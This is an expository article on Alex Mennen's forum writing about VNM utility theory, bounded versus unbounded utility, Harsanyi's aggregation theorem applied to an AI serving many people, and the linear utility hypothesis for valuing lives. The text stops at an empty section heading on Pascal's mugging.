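# Alex Mennen on utility theory, the aggregation of values and logical uncertainty

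## Who is Alex Mennen, and what does the theorem behind his work guarantee?

Alex Mennen is a mathematical logician who has written about decision theory and artificial intelligence since about 2012. Most of his posts are on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and AI, where he uses the name AlexMennen. Others are on the Agent Foundations forum, a smaller site for technical work on how AI systems ought to reason. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Alex Jacob Mennen*, he received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles in 2022, under Artem Chernikov, with the dissertation *Convexity in Valued Fields and Semi-equations*. His forum posts instead discuss how an AI should weigh the wishes of many people, whether a hundred times as many lives are worth a hundred times as much, how to reason about mathematics one has not yet worked out, and how AI could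 become dangerous. His arguments about value start from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's VNM theorem, and several of his disputes are about cases that the theorem leaves open.

### The four axioms

The theorem dates from 1944 and concerns choices among lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes: a 70% chance of a concert and a 30% chance of an evening at home is one, and so is the certainty of the concert. A finite lottery has finitely many possible outcomes. In roughly the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses, the axioms are these:

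- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- *Continuity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence.* Mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers.

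If an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a real number, such that the agent always prefers the finite lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Such an agent is VNM-rational.

Suppose someone prefers a concert to a dinner out, and a dinner out to an evening at home. Let the concert have utility 1 and the evening at home utility 0. By continuity, some gamble between the concert and home is exactly as good as the dinner. If that gamble gives a 70% chance of the concert, the dinner has utility 0.7. Now suppose the person must choose between L, which gives even odds of the concert or the dinner, and M, which gives an 80% chance of the concert and a 20% chance of home. By independence, replacing the dinner in L with the equivalent gamble makes L neither better nor worse. L then gives an 85% chance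 of the concert and a 15% chance of home, so the person prefers it to M. Expected utility gives the same ranking, with 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 for L and 0.8 for M.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 20 and add 10, home, dinner and concert become 10, 24 and 30, and L still has the higher expected utility, 27 to 26. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in their zero point and the size of a degree. A utility of 24 therefore means nothing by itself, but ratios of differences are meaningful because they stay the same. On either scale, the step from home to dinner is 70% of the step from home to concert.

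The VNM theorem does not show that an agent who breaks an axiom will suffer for it. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that neither this theorem nor a later one by Leonard Savage has anything in it about exploitation or about choosing options that are worse whatever happens. Arguments for those conclusions need further assumptions.

### What the numbers do and do not measure

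Much of *VNM expected utility theory*, an April 2010 LessWrong post, warns against reading "utility" as happiness. Its writer, listed as Academian on LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* page, said that VNM utility characterises decisions. Someone who won't stake $100 on a 10% chance of $1,000 isn't making a mistake; for them, u($100) is larger than 0.1 × u($1,000) + 0.9 × u($0). Academian preferred the word "welfare" for how well a person's life goes, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished experienced utility from decision utility. A VNM-rational agent cannot sacrifice its own utility for others. If it gives its money away, then giving had the higher expected utility, though its welfare may well fall. VNM utilities also can't be compared between people, since each person's scale and zero point are arbitrary. This is an obvious difficulty for Mennen's proposal that an AI add people's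 utilities together.

Academian also defended independence against a common objection. A parent is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but would rather toss a coin because that is fair. Independence forbids this preference, because it requires an even mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either. The obvious fix is to redescribe the outcome as "son gets the car after a fair toss". Academian conceded that this damages the theorem, whose proof assumes that the agent does not care where the randomness comes from, and argued instead that the parent's taste for fairness is too slight to count as a preference when more serious things are at stake.

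Academian considered continuity the theory's biggest shortcoming. The axiom implies that anyone who prefers green socks to red ones must accept some tiny loss in the probability of immortality to get the green pair. In 1952 Melvin Hausner showed that without the axiom, an agent has several utility functions in order of importance and consults the second only when the first gives a tie. The first might cover immortality and extinction, and the second socks and ice cream. Academian saw this kind of ranking in a statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he would not trade an 80% chance of living forever for a very slightly higher chance of any finite number of years. In practice the lower utility functions seldom matter, because exact ties in the first are rare, and an agent who has not yet found a difference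 there has reason to keep looking for one before consulting the second.

### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

The sum in the theorem is finite. In February 2013, Mennen pointed out that this is a real restriction, because an agent can obey all four axioms over infinite lotteries too without maximising expected utility there. One example uses infinitely many outcomes O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on, and a lottery that gives O₁ with probability 1/2, O₂ with probability 1/4, O₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. No finite mixture of outcomes equals this lottery, so a valuation that respects finite mixtures can give it any value. If every outcome has value 0 and the lottery has value 1, the agent is indifferent among the outcomes but strictly prefers the lottery to any of them. The construction uses the axiom of choice, and Mennen agreed with a commenter who doubted that it has any bearing on agents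 in the real world.

He therefore proposed, as a separate hypothesis, that a rational agent should maximise expected utility over infinite lotteries as well as finite ones. Whoever accepts this must also accept that utility is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed numbers. The St Petersburg game, a puzzle Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, shows why. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives $2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected payout (1/2 × 2, then 1/4 × 4, then 1/8 × 8), so the total is infinite. When the prizes are money, the expected utility can still be finite, because the millionth dollar may matter less than the first. If utility is the base-2 logarithm of the prize, for example, the game is worth the same as a sure $4. But if utility has no upper limit, there are outcomes worth at least 2, 4,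 8, 16 units and so on, and a game with those outcomes as prizes has no finite expected utility.

Calling the game's value "infinity" does not help, because it violates continuity. Suppose A is better than B, and the game is better than both. Continuity requires some mixture of the game and B to be exactly as good as A. But any mixture that gives the game a positive probability, however small, has infinite value and so is better than A, and the mixture that gives it zero probability is just B, which is worse than A.

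Savage's 1954 theorem also implies that utility is bounded. The VNM theorem takes probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. The bound comes from his seventh axiom, P7. Roughly, if one gamble is at least as good as every prize that a second gamble could pay, then it is at least as good as the second gamble. Suppose utility is unbounded, and let S be the St Petersburg game in units of utility. S is better than any prize it could pay, because its first k tosses alone are worth k units, for any k. Let S′ be the same game with the first prize raised from 2 to 3. By P7, S is at least as good as S′. But the two games differ only when the first toss lands heads, and S′ pays more in that case, so S′ is strictly better by another of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Utility must therefore be bounded to avoid the contradiction.

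### The exchange of 2017

Mennen argued for bounded utility again in 2017, using concrete cases, and the LessWrong commenter Sniffnoy told him he had left out the most fundamental reason. Sniffnoy argued that utility functions are justified in decision theory by theorems like these two, and that neither theorem supports an unbounded function on infinite gambles. Since almost any real choice has infinitely many possible results, a function that fails on such gambles is close to useless. Unboundedness also lacks the appeal of P7, which one can see a rational agent ought to obey.

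Mennen replied that he did not know Savage's theorem but had often made the same case from the VNM theorem. The answer he usually got was that no evidence could lead a person to believe in some infinite lotteries. Suppose the prior probability of outcome n is 2/3ⁿ. To change this to 1/2ⁿ for every n, the evidence would have to multiply the probability of outcome n by (3/2)ⁿ/2, which grows without limit. Evidence that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up can multiply a probability by a thousand at most, and outcome 19 already needs more than that. If outcome n is worth 2ⁿ, this person's expected utility starts at 4 and stays finite whatever they observe. They never face a St Petersburg game, so on this argument their utility function doesn't need to handle one.

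The defence is sound, but it depends on the prior. Many people who discuss idealised reasoning favour a Solomonoff prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight that shrinks with the length of the shortest program that generates it. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* contains an argument that expected utility diverges under such a prior. A program can specify a huge number m in about log m bits, so a world built around m has a weight of roughly 1/m. The program can also include everything observed so far, so no observation counts against it. If the value of such worlds grows with m, the expected utility sum has no limit. An unbounded utility function therefore needs a prior that makes high stakes improbable because they are high, which a preference for simplicity alone doesn't do.

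Mennen's own reply was more abstract. He asked why the utility function should be valid even on the infinite lotteries that a person could come to believe in. Assuming that the preference relation is closed in the strong topology would guarantee this, but he remarked that the assumption implies that utility is bounded. He didn't give the proof there, though it is short.

Measure the distance between two lotteries by adding up the differences in the probability they give each outcome. Preferences are closed if they survive limits: when every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as A, and the sequence converges to B, then B is at least as good as A. Now let A be strictly better than B, and let utility be unbounded above. For each n there is an outcome Cₙ with

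u(Cₙ) ≥ u(B) + n(u(A) − u(B)).

Let Mₙ be the lottery that gives Cₙ with probability 1/n and B otherwise. Its expected utility is

u(B) + (1/n)(u(Cₙ) − u(B)) ≥ u(B) + (u(A) − u(B)) = u(A),

so every Mₙ is at least as good as A. Yet Mₙ differs from B by at most 2/n, and the sequence converges to B. Closure then makes B at least as good as A, which contradicts the starting point. If utility is unbounded below, the same argument works with A mixed with ever smaller chances of ever worse outcomes.

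Each Mₙ is a finite lottery with at most two outcomes when A and B are themselves outcomes, so a believer in unbounded utility cannot answer the proof by saying that infinite lotteries are unreachable. They can instead reject closure, which is less desperate than it may sound. Closure means that, for any A better than B, there is some probability so small that shifting it from B to something else can never make up the difference, whatever the something else is. A person who thinks that large enough stakes can outweigh any improbability denies exactly that. The proof shows that unbounded utility requires rejecting closure, but not that nobody could reasonably reject it. Mennen seems to have seen this problem, since he told Sniffnoy that he had dropped this argument in favour of showing that unbounded utilities "still suggest insane behavior in concrete situations", such as handing money to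 a stranger who claims that an astronomical number of lives depends on it.

### Keeping unbounded utility, and the price

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found a version of the conflict that does without utility functions altogether. His *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) assumes neither completeness nor transitivity. It needs a baseline X₀ and an endless sequence X₁, X₂, X₃, … in which each outcome is worse than a coin flip between the next one and the baseline (X₀ itself being worse than a flip between X₀ and X₁). It also needs a dominance rule: replacing every part of a lottery, even infinitely many parts, with something better makes the lottery better. Consider

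X = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

and replace each X₀ by the flip between X₀ and X₁, each X₁ by the flip between X₀ and X₂, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement. But collect the terms, and X₀ again has probability ½, X₁ has ¼, X₂ has ⅛. The improved lottery is X, so X is better than itself.

The problem is worse if outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Christiano constructed a single lottery that can be split into parts that are all worse than a fixed outcome, or split differently into parts that are all better than that same outcome. One reader commented on the post that he and Mennen had been making more or less the same point for years.

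Christiano's readers objected to the infinite mixtures. Some suggested that unbounded utility is harmless as long as very good and very bad events are unlikely enough, and that an agent needs preferences only over a set of lotteries closed under finite mixing. This view is consistent, but Christiano answered that his actual beliefs about the number of happy people in the universe already diverge as in the St Petersburg paradox, so it excludes his own situation. He also doubted that limiting every belief to finitely many outcomes was a stable position. Parents deciding how to raise a child face a mixture of all the decisions the child might ever face, and if there are infinitely many of those decisions, the parents' choice has infinitely many possible outcomes.

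*Utility need not be bounded*, a reply to Sniffnoy, carries out the exclusion inside Savage's own framework. It describes revised axioms that admit every model of Savage's and also some with unbounded utility. The St Petersburg game keeps a second-class status, like a function whose integral is infinite, while wilder games, with prizes of alternating sign, are excluded like functions with no integral. One critic compared this to escaping Arrow's theorem on voting by declaring the awkward elections out of scope, since people do give such offers some credence and can say which they would take. The reply was that having preferences about everything imaginable means breaking reasonable-sounding rules. Both points seem right, so the defender has a consistent theory that can't answer some questions people can ask.

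Another group of proposals changes the rule for comparing gambles. Mark Colyvan's rule, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes the difference in utility between two acts in each state of the world and then averages the differences. If every prize in the St Petersburg game is raised by one unit, the original and improved games both have infinite expected utility, but under Colyvan's rule the improved game is better by exactly one unit. The rule can therefore compare games that depend on the same coin tosses, but it still gives no number for swapping a St Petersburg ticket for a sure prize.

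In *Infinite Prospects* (2021), Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs considered what the holder of such a ticket would do. If she looks at the result and finds she has won 64 units, she will give them up and pay a fee for a new ticket, because a new ticket is worth more to her than any finite prize. She would do the same whatever she had won. Before looking, she can foresee that she will end up paying the fee for a ticket no better than the one she already has, so she will pay to stay ignorant. They argued that the usual reasons for the sure-thing principle do not depend on the number of possibilities being finite, so someone who rejects the infinite version can no longer use those reasons to support the finite one. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* uses this against the view that one should maximise expected total welfare, because the arguments for expected utility are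 also arguments against using it with an unbounded total.

Their positive result connects to Hausner's work. If we drop continuity but require independence for infinite mixtures, the agent's utilities form a ranked series of bounded scales. Finite goods cannot gain value without bound on any single scale, but someone who cares about immortality without limit can still put it on a scale above every finite lifespan.

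## Should an AI that serves everyone add up people's utilities?

The VNM theorem gives each person a utility function with an arbitrary scale, so the theorem alone provides no way to add one person's utility to another's. Mennen thinks an AI that acts for many people should add their utilities anyway. He argued for this in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, posted on LessWrong in January 2013. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Even then, people might want different things, so the AI needs a way to combine their wishes.

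Mennen wrote that the obvious way to combine people's utilities is to agree on a common scale and add them up. He argued that readers who disliked this should learn to like it, because of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under any other method, the AI can make a choice that is worse for everyone than another available option.

### From unanimity to a weighted sum

Mennen's version of the theorem has three axioms:

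1. Every person is VNM-rational, and so is the AI.
2. If every person prefers A to B, the AI prefers A to B.
3. There is at least one pair, A and B, such that every person prefers A to B.

A and B can be lotteries as well as sure outcomes. It follows that the AI maximises the expected value of

c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where u₁ is a utility function for person 1, and so on, and the c's are fixed weights. Axiom 2 is the Pareto condition, and axiom 3 just guarantees that it has something to apply to. Mennen thought axiom 3 would almost always be true. Even terrorists who hate your freedom, he remarked, care a little about something other than the opposite of what you care about.

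In place of axioms 2 and 3, Harsanyi had required the AI to be indifferent between A and B whenever everyone else is. This looks harder to defend, since an AI with a preference of its own where nobody else cares seems to do no harm. Mennen's proof shows how it can. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. By axiom 3 there are also C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. Take a small probability p and compare

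L = pC + (1 − p)A with M = pD + (1 − p)B.

Everyone prefers L, because A and B are equally good to them and C is better than D. By axiom 2 the AI must prefer L too, however small p is. But if the AI preferred B to A, that preference would outweigh whatever it gained from C over D for a small enough p, and it would choose M against everyone's wishes. So it does not prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B swapped shows that it does not prefer A to B either, so it is indifferent between them.

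The rest is linear algebra, and Mennen sketched a version in the comments. With finitely many outcomes, a utility function is a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If the AI's list is not a weighted sum of the people's lists (plus a constant, which doesn't affect preferences), there are two lotteries that every person values equally but the AI does not, which violates Harsanyi's condition.

The weights could still be negative. Mennen said that Harsanyi's axioms imply nothing about their signs, and that his own rule out negative weights if the utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that none can be built from the others. In that case there are choices where everyone prefers A to B but one person cares far more than the rest, and an AI that counted this person negatively would choose B. A commenter's attempted counterexample illustrates the point. Three people have these utilities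 for four outcomes:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Among sure outcomes, the only unanimous preference is for Z over W, and the AI shares it. The AI's utility function is Alice's plus Bob's minus Charlie's, though the commenter thought it was not a weighted sum. Mennen replied that all three people prefer an even gamble between X and Y to W, while the AI is indifferent. The AI therefore fails axiom 2 when lotteries are included.

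An AI that gives one person a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 still satisfies all three axioms, as Mennen agreed when the same commenter raised this case. He added that requiring a weighted sum does not rule out every bad method. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, describe a stronger Pareto condition, which requires the AI to prefer A to B whenever somebody does and nobody prefers B. This makes every weight positive, though a weight could still be as small as one in a trillion.

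### A separate term for equality

Mennen expected readers to object that the AI should also care about equality. He answered that equality is good only because people are risk averse, and their utility functions already reflect that. Adding a separate term for equality could produce an AI that overrules everybody.

Suppose two people can have either a fair coin toss, which gives them utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1), or a sure option, which gives them (0.4, 0.4). Both prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. An AI that maximises the sum of the utilities minus the gap between them would score the coin toss at 0, because both outcomes have a sum of 1 and a gap of 1. It would score the sure option at 0.8 and impose it against both people's wishes. An egalitarian can reply that the coin toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. But both of them know that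 and still prefer it, so it is hard to say for whose sake the AI is overruling them.

A better egalitarian rule measures the gap between expected utilities. Before the toss each person expects 0.5, so the gap is 0, the coin scores 1, and the AI agrees with everyone. But this AI breaks axiom 1 instead, because it ranks the coin above both of the coin's possible results, which violates independence. The parent with one car and two children did the same. One of Mennen's commenters made this point about rolling a die for a slice of pie. The commenter thought that most ways of combining preferences violate axiom 1 rather than axiom 2, and that this is "not inherently horrible".

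This objection is stronger than any complaint about axiom 2, since Mennen defended axiom 1 only by saying that people widely agree that any rational agent must satisfy it. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to obey such an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced AIs will obey it. People usually support both claims with a money-pump argument, in which an agent that breaks the axiom accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Such arguments concern individuals, so someone designing an AI to be fair still needs a reason to think that a group's choices should follow the same rules.

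One reply in the thread tried to supply a reason by dropping the demand that the AI be VNM-rational and strengthening axiom 2. Under the stronger axiom, given a probability distribution over the choices the AI might face, no other way of choosing should be better for everyone in expectation. Suppose person x values outcomes A, B and C at 0, 1 and 4, and person y values them at 4, 1 and 0. The AI will face either A against B or B against C, with equal probability. If it always maximises the lower of the two utilities, it picks B both times, and each person expects 1. If it maximises the sum, it picks A in the first case and C in the second, and each person expects 2, so both would prefer the AI that maximises the sum.

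The example counts against applying the egalitarian rule one choice at a time. An AI that applied the rule to its whole plan would also choose A in one case and C in the other, since that plan gives each person 2. Some weighted sum will describe what such an AI does, but the weights depend on the situations it expects to face, so the sum doesn't replace the egalitarian rule.

### Whose utilities, and on what scale?

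Mennen's original post advised readers to "listen to the math" when their intuitions conflicted with it. A commenter objected that this overstated his case, because anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can reject a premise. Mennen agreed and edited the post. He also added a premise he had left unstated, that the set of people and their preferences is fixed. If the AI's goals followed a changing population, people could shift the total in their favour by creating, killing or altering others.

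Fixing the population means choosing a date. One suggestion in the thread was to count everyone alive at the singularity, when such an AI takes off. But this rewards people for having many like-minded children beforehand, or for killing those who disagree. One commenter imagined the United States attacking Russia with nuclear weapons just before the deadline. Another suggestion was to use a date that had already passed, such as the day of the discussion. This removes the incentive, but it leaves out everyone born later unless the people who count care about them.

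Actual people are not VNM-rational either. The defence in the thread was to treat them as having underlying VNM-rational preferences that only imperfectly determine their decisions. Another commenter expected the extrapolation in CEV to produce rational preferences before any utilities were added. Both answers assume there is a single right way to make a person's preferences rational. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, allow some options to remain incomparable. They represent each person by a set of utility functions, and the Pareto condition then leads to a set of weighted sums. So the theorem still holds without completeness, but an AI built on it may be unable to rank options when the sums disagree.

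A common first worry about adding utilities is the utility monster, a being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that the AI gives it everything. Mennen initially dismissed the problem because he relied on a Wikipedia article that defined the term wrongly. He later proposed multiplying the monster's utility function by a small number. A more general version in the thread is to rescale everyone's utilities to fit between the same two bounds. This is possible only if utility is bounded, which Mennen believes for other reasons.

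Rescaling has its own difficulties, which came up two months later in the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013). Suppose Ann values A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. B wins with 1.3, and A and C get 1 each. If C is removed and each person's values are rescaled so that their best remaining option is worth 1 and their worst 0, A and B tie, even though C had lost. The AI can avoid this by fixing the scale once, over every possible outcome, but somebody has to choose that scale. The commenter gwern pointed out that without a scale people have an incentive to become utility monsters, as parties have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes.

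In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said he would not want to trade whole stars turned into paperclips against single small sentient beings on equal terms, even if the trade left him better off. He suggested scaling utilities by the amount of matter each side affects. Mennen asked how this was incompatible with a sum in which the paperclip maximiser's weight is tiny or zero. It is compatible, but the moral judgement then lies entirely in choosing the weight, which the theorem does not determine.

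Giving people's utility functions equal weight is not always fair, as a commenter showed with another example in the 2013 thread. An egoist cares only about his own happiness, e. An altruist cares about the average of his happiness and hers, (e + a)/2. Adding their utility functions gives 1.5e + 0.5a, so the egoist's happiness counts three times as much as the altruist's. The commenter thought the altruist should get extra weight, and that one could even argue for using her function alone.

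One commenter asked whether a parliament could avoid the problem. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes such a model, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. The reply was that such a parliament probably violates axiom 1, and might not even choose consistently between the same two options. Its advantage is that nobody has to write down the theories' utility functions, because each delegate only has to make decisions. Any Pareto-optimal choice the parliament makes also maximizes some weighted sum of the theories' utilities. But as a commenter observed, this doesn't mean the parliament is really adding up utilities, just as a computation that produces a whole number above 1 isn't necessarily multiplying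 primes.

### Paperclips and staples

The hardest case for Mennen is one where the parties could simply refuse to cooperate. A commenter described two agents, one of which gets utility 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, while the other wants staples in the same way. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning, and 40% of the time they both lose. An AI acting for both of them could do one of the following:

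| | Paperclip agent | Staple agent |
|---|---|---|
| Let them fight | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Make paperclips | 1 | 0 |
| Make staples | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin between the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A lottery is the only option that both agents prefer to fighting, and any chance of paperclips between 30% and 70% works. But if the AI maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weight a for the paperclip agent and b for the staple agent, then paperclips score a, staples score b, and a coin toss scores (a + b)/2, which is never higher than both. If a is even slightly larger than b, the AI makes paperclips for certain, and the staple agent, foreseeing this, prefers to fight. If the weights are equal, the AI might toss the coin, but it doesn't prefer that to making only paperclips or only staples.

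The paperclip case doesn't contradict the theorem, because Axiom 2 applies only when everyone agrees, and the paperclip agent favors an AI that makes paperclips. The case does violate a further requirement, that nobody should expect to do worse than they would without the AI. One commenter found this requirement obviously unreasonable, since it would protect a kidnapper who gets most of his utility from keeping a slave. Another accepted that agents with such uncompromising goals would lose out, and expected that real people, given time to reflect, would not have them. The commenter who had raised the case answered that the designers don't entirely get to decide whom the AI may harm, because people who expect to lose have a reason to shut the project down. That seems right as a point about politics, and an AI project that needs many governments to tolerate it can't ignore this objection.

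Dai (2008) had already described this problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, using a threshold of 60%, as an obstacle to two AIs merging into one. He concluded that decision theory was designed for individuals, and that AIs representing groups may need a broader notion of rationality.

The usual repair, which a commenter attributed to Yudkowsky, is to toss the coin before building the AI. If it lands heads, the agents build a VNM-rational AI that wants paperclips, and if tails, one that wants staples. Each agent expects a utility of 0.5, and both agree to the plan. Another commenter said that this works for any point on the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no alternative improves on for everyone. The critic accepted the mathematics but called the plan a hack, because the agents have to find a fair compromise themselves and the finished AI has only the winner's values.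 In reply, the critic was asked what "joint preferences" could mean here.

The coin toss is good enough for Mennen's purposes, because the resulting AI does maximise a weighted sum, with weights of (1, 0) or (0, 1). But the agents have to commit to the result in advance, because the loser would rather fight for a 30% chance than accept none. They also have to agree on the coin's odds. Any odds from 30:70 to 70:30 are better for both agents than fighting, so they have to bargain over the odds instead of the weights.

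### Utility and well-being

Economists have mainly disputed whether the theorem has anything to do with utilitarianism. Amartya Sen argued that it only represents the observer's preferences in a convenient form, and John Weymark developed the objection. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, lists it among the unsettled questions about the result. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarises the objection by saying that Harsanyi may have shown that overall good is a sum of VNM utilities, but he did nothing to connect those utilities with well-being.

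If an AI adds up people's VNM utilities with equal weights, how equally it divides well-being depends on their attitudes to risk, and it isn't obvious why those should settle what is fair. Suppose we could measure well-being, and the AI has 100 units to distribute between two people. If both are cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of their well-being, giving each person 50 units yields a total utility of about 14.1, and giving everything to one yields 10. The AI therefore divides the units equally, although a classical utilitarian would be indifferent. If both love risk, with a utility equal to the square of their well-being, an equal division yields 5,000 and giving everything to one yields 10,000, so the AI gives everything to one person.

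Mennen partly concedes this. He warned in the post that twice as much utility does not mean twice as much goodness, and his AI is meant to carry out people's preferences, which may be enough for CEV. But his remark that equality is good *only* because people are risk averse is an ethical claim that the theorem cannot support.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answered Sen by developing a hint of his own. They start with an independent utilitarian ranking, which judges riskless options by the sum of individual utilities. They then prove that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions judges social states by a weighted version of that sum. The square-root pair shows how much this assumes. A VNM-rational observer can't rank sure outcomes by the pair's total well-being and also respect all their unanimous choices between lotteries, because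 Harsanyi's theorem would make the observer add square roots instead. So the answer helps those who already believe in a utilitarian sum that extends to risky choices, but Sen doubted that the theorem gives anyone a reason to believe in one.

According to the philosopher Jake Nebel, John Broome's answer is that when we judge that a benefit to one person should be given more weight than a benefit to another, we also determine that it is the greater benefit. On this view, we use the theorem's conclusion to compare people. This would not help the designer of an AI much, since they would have to decide whose benefits count for more before they could make the comparison.

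### When people disagree about the facts

Everything so far assumes that people agree on the probabilities, but Dai's post includes a case where they don't. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. The contents are worth 3 units of utility to each AI, and the dollar is worth 2 if spent elsewhere. Each is 90% sure of the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from an attempt, which is more than 2, so each will try. If they merge and average their beliefs, each combination has a 45% chance and an attempt is worth only 1.35, so the merged AI doesn't try. They refuse to merge because they know this.

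Even a unanimous preference is suspect when it rests on conflicting beliefs. If the paperclip and staple agents are each 90% sure of winning their fight, both prefer fighting to a fair coin toss. An AI that strictly obeys axiom 2 must then let them fight, although at most one of them can win. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity. Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, trace the formal difficulty to Philippe Mongin, who showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people's beliefs differ.

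A commenter raised this literature in Mennen's thread and was told that an AI could estimate probabilities better than anyone else. Axiom 2 could then refer to what people would prefer if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI does. This fits CEV, which is already defined by what people would want if they knew more, and it stops the pointless fight. The commenter wasn't sure this was enough, because people may start from different priors and still disagree once they have more information. The revised axiom also weakens the post's main appeal. Mennen had asked whether readers would accept an AI that makes a choice humanity unanimously disagrees with, and under the revision the answer is sometimes yes.

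Pivato and Tchouante (2024) found a way to add up utilities without settling whose beliefs are right. They apply the Pareto condition only to gambles on events whose probabilities nearly everyone agrees about. For instance, on almost any forecast, the sixth decimal place of tomorrow's temperature is about equally likely to be odd or even. This restricted condition is enough to make the group's values a weighted sum of individual utilities, without constraining the group's beliefs. An AI could therefore add up people's utilities while using its own probabilities.

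## Is a hundred times as many lives a hundred times as good?

An AI that adds up people's utilities inherits their attitudes to very large numbers. If they think a hundred times as many happy lives are a hundred times as good, it will risk almost everything for a small chance of a much larger population. In December 2017, Mennen argued on LessWrong that people who discuss decision theory often assume that humans value lives this way, and that this is a very poor description of what humans want.

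He called the assumption the Linear Utility Hypothesis. It holds that the value of an additional experience doesn't depend on what else exists. If a planet where humans and other animals live for a while before dying out is 1 unit better than nothing, then n copies of that planet are n units better than nothing.

It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that utility is nearly linear over the range of a single choice, since any smooth curve looks straight close up and most choices affect only a tiny part of the world. People often give this as a reason for paying ten times as much to save 20,000 birds as to save 2,000. But suppose utility is the square root of the population. In a world of 8 billion people, saving 20,000 of them is ten times as good as saving 2,000, to within one part in a million, yet a world with four times as many people is only twice as good. Mennen was sympathetic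 to the weaker claim, but it is little help with choices that decide the fate of everyone.

### Gambling with a civilisation

Mennen's main case is a choice between two futures for humanity. In the first, it grows into a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives. In the second, there is a 10% chance of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. Under the Linear Utility Hypothesis, the first option is worth 10¹⁰⁰ and the second is worth 0.1 × 10¹⁰² = 10¹⁰¹, so the gamble is ten times better. Mennen thought almost everyone would call the gamble crazy. The probabilities are ordinary, so nobody can dismiss the case by saying they are too small to take seriously.

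One commenter objected that extinction is worse than a mere absence of happy people. If extinction has a value of −X, the gamble is worth 10¹⁰¹ − 0.9X, which is less than 10¹⁰⁰ whenever X is above 10¹⁰¹. Mennen replied that large enough populations outweigh any fixed penalty. With X = 10¹⁰², for example, an agent refuses the original gamble but still gives up a guaranteed 10¹¹⁰ lives for a 10% chance of 10¹¹². The commenter then said that no finite population could justify a 90% risk of extinction. Mennen called this a reasonable value judgement, but it requires a penalty that grows with the population at stake, which the hypothesis doesn't allow.

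The case counts against linearity but doesn't show that utility is bounded. If utility is the square root of the population, the two options are equal, at 10⁵⁰ each. If it grows more slowly, as the logarithm of one plus the population does, the sure thing is better, even though utility still has no upper limit. A bound doesn't guarantee the cautious choice either, since a function that levels off only around 10¹⁵⁰ is nearly linear up to 10¹⁰², which makes the gamble better.

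In Mennen's smaller example, you can live normally for n more years, or live the next year normally and then repeat it n times, losing your memory of it before each repetition. He expected nearly everyone to choose the normal life, even if next year will be better than the average of the years to come. If a life were worth the sum of its years, the repetition would be better in that case, but people also care how their experiences fit together. The example is weaker than the gamble because a defender of the hypothesis could accept this and add up whole lives instead of years.

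### Pascal's mugging

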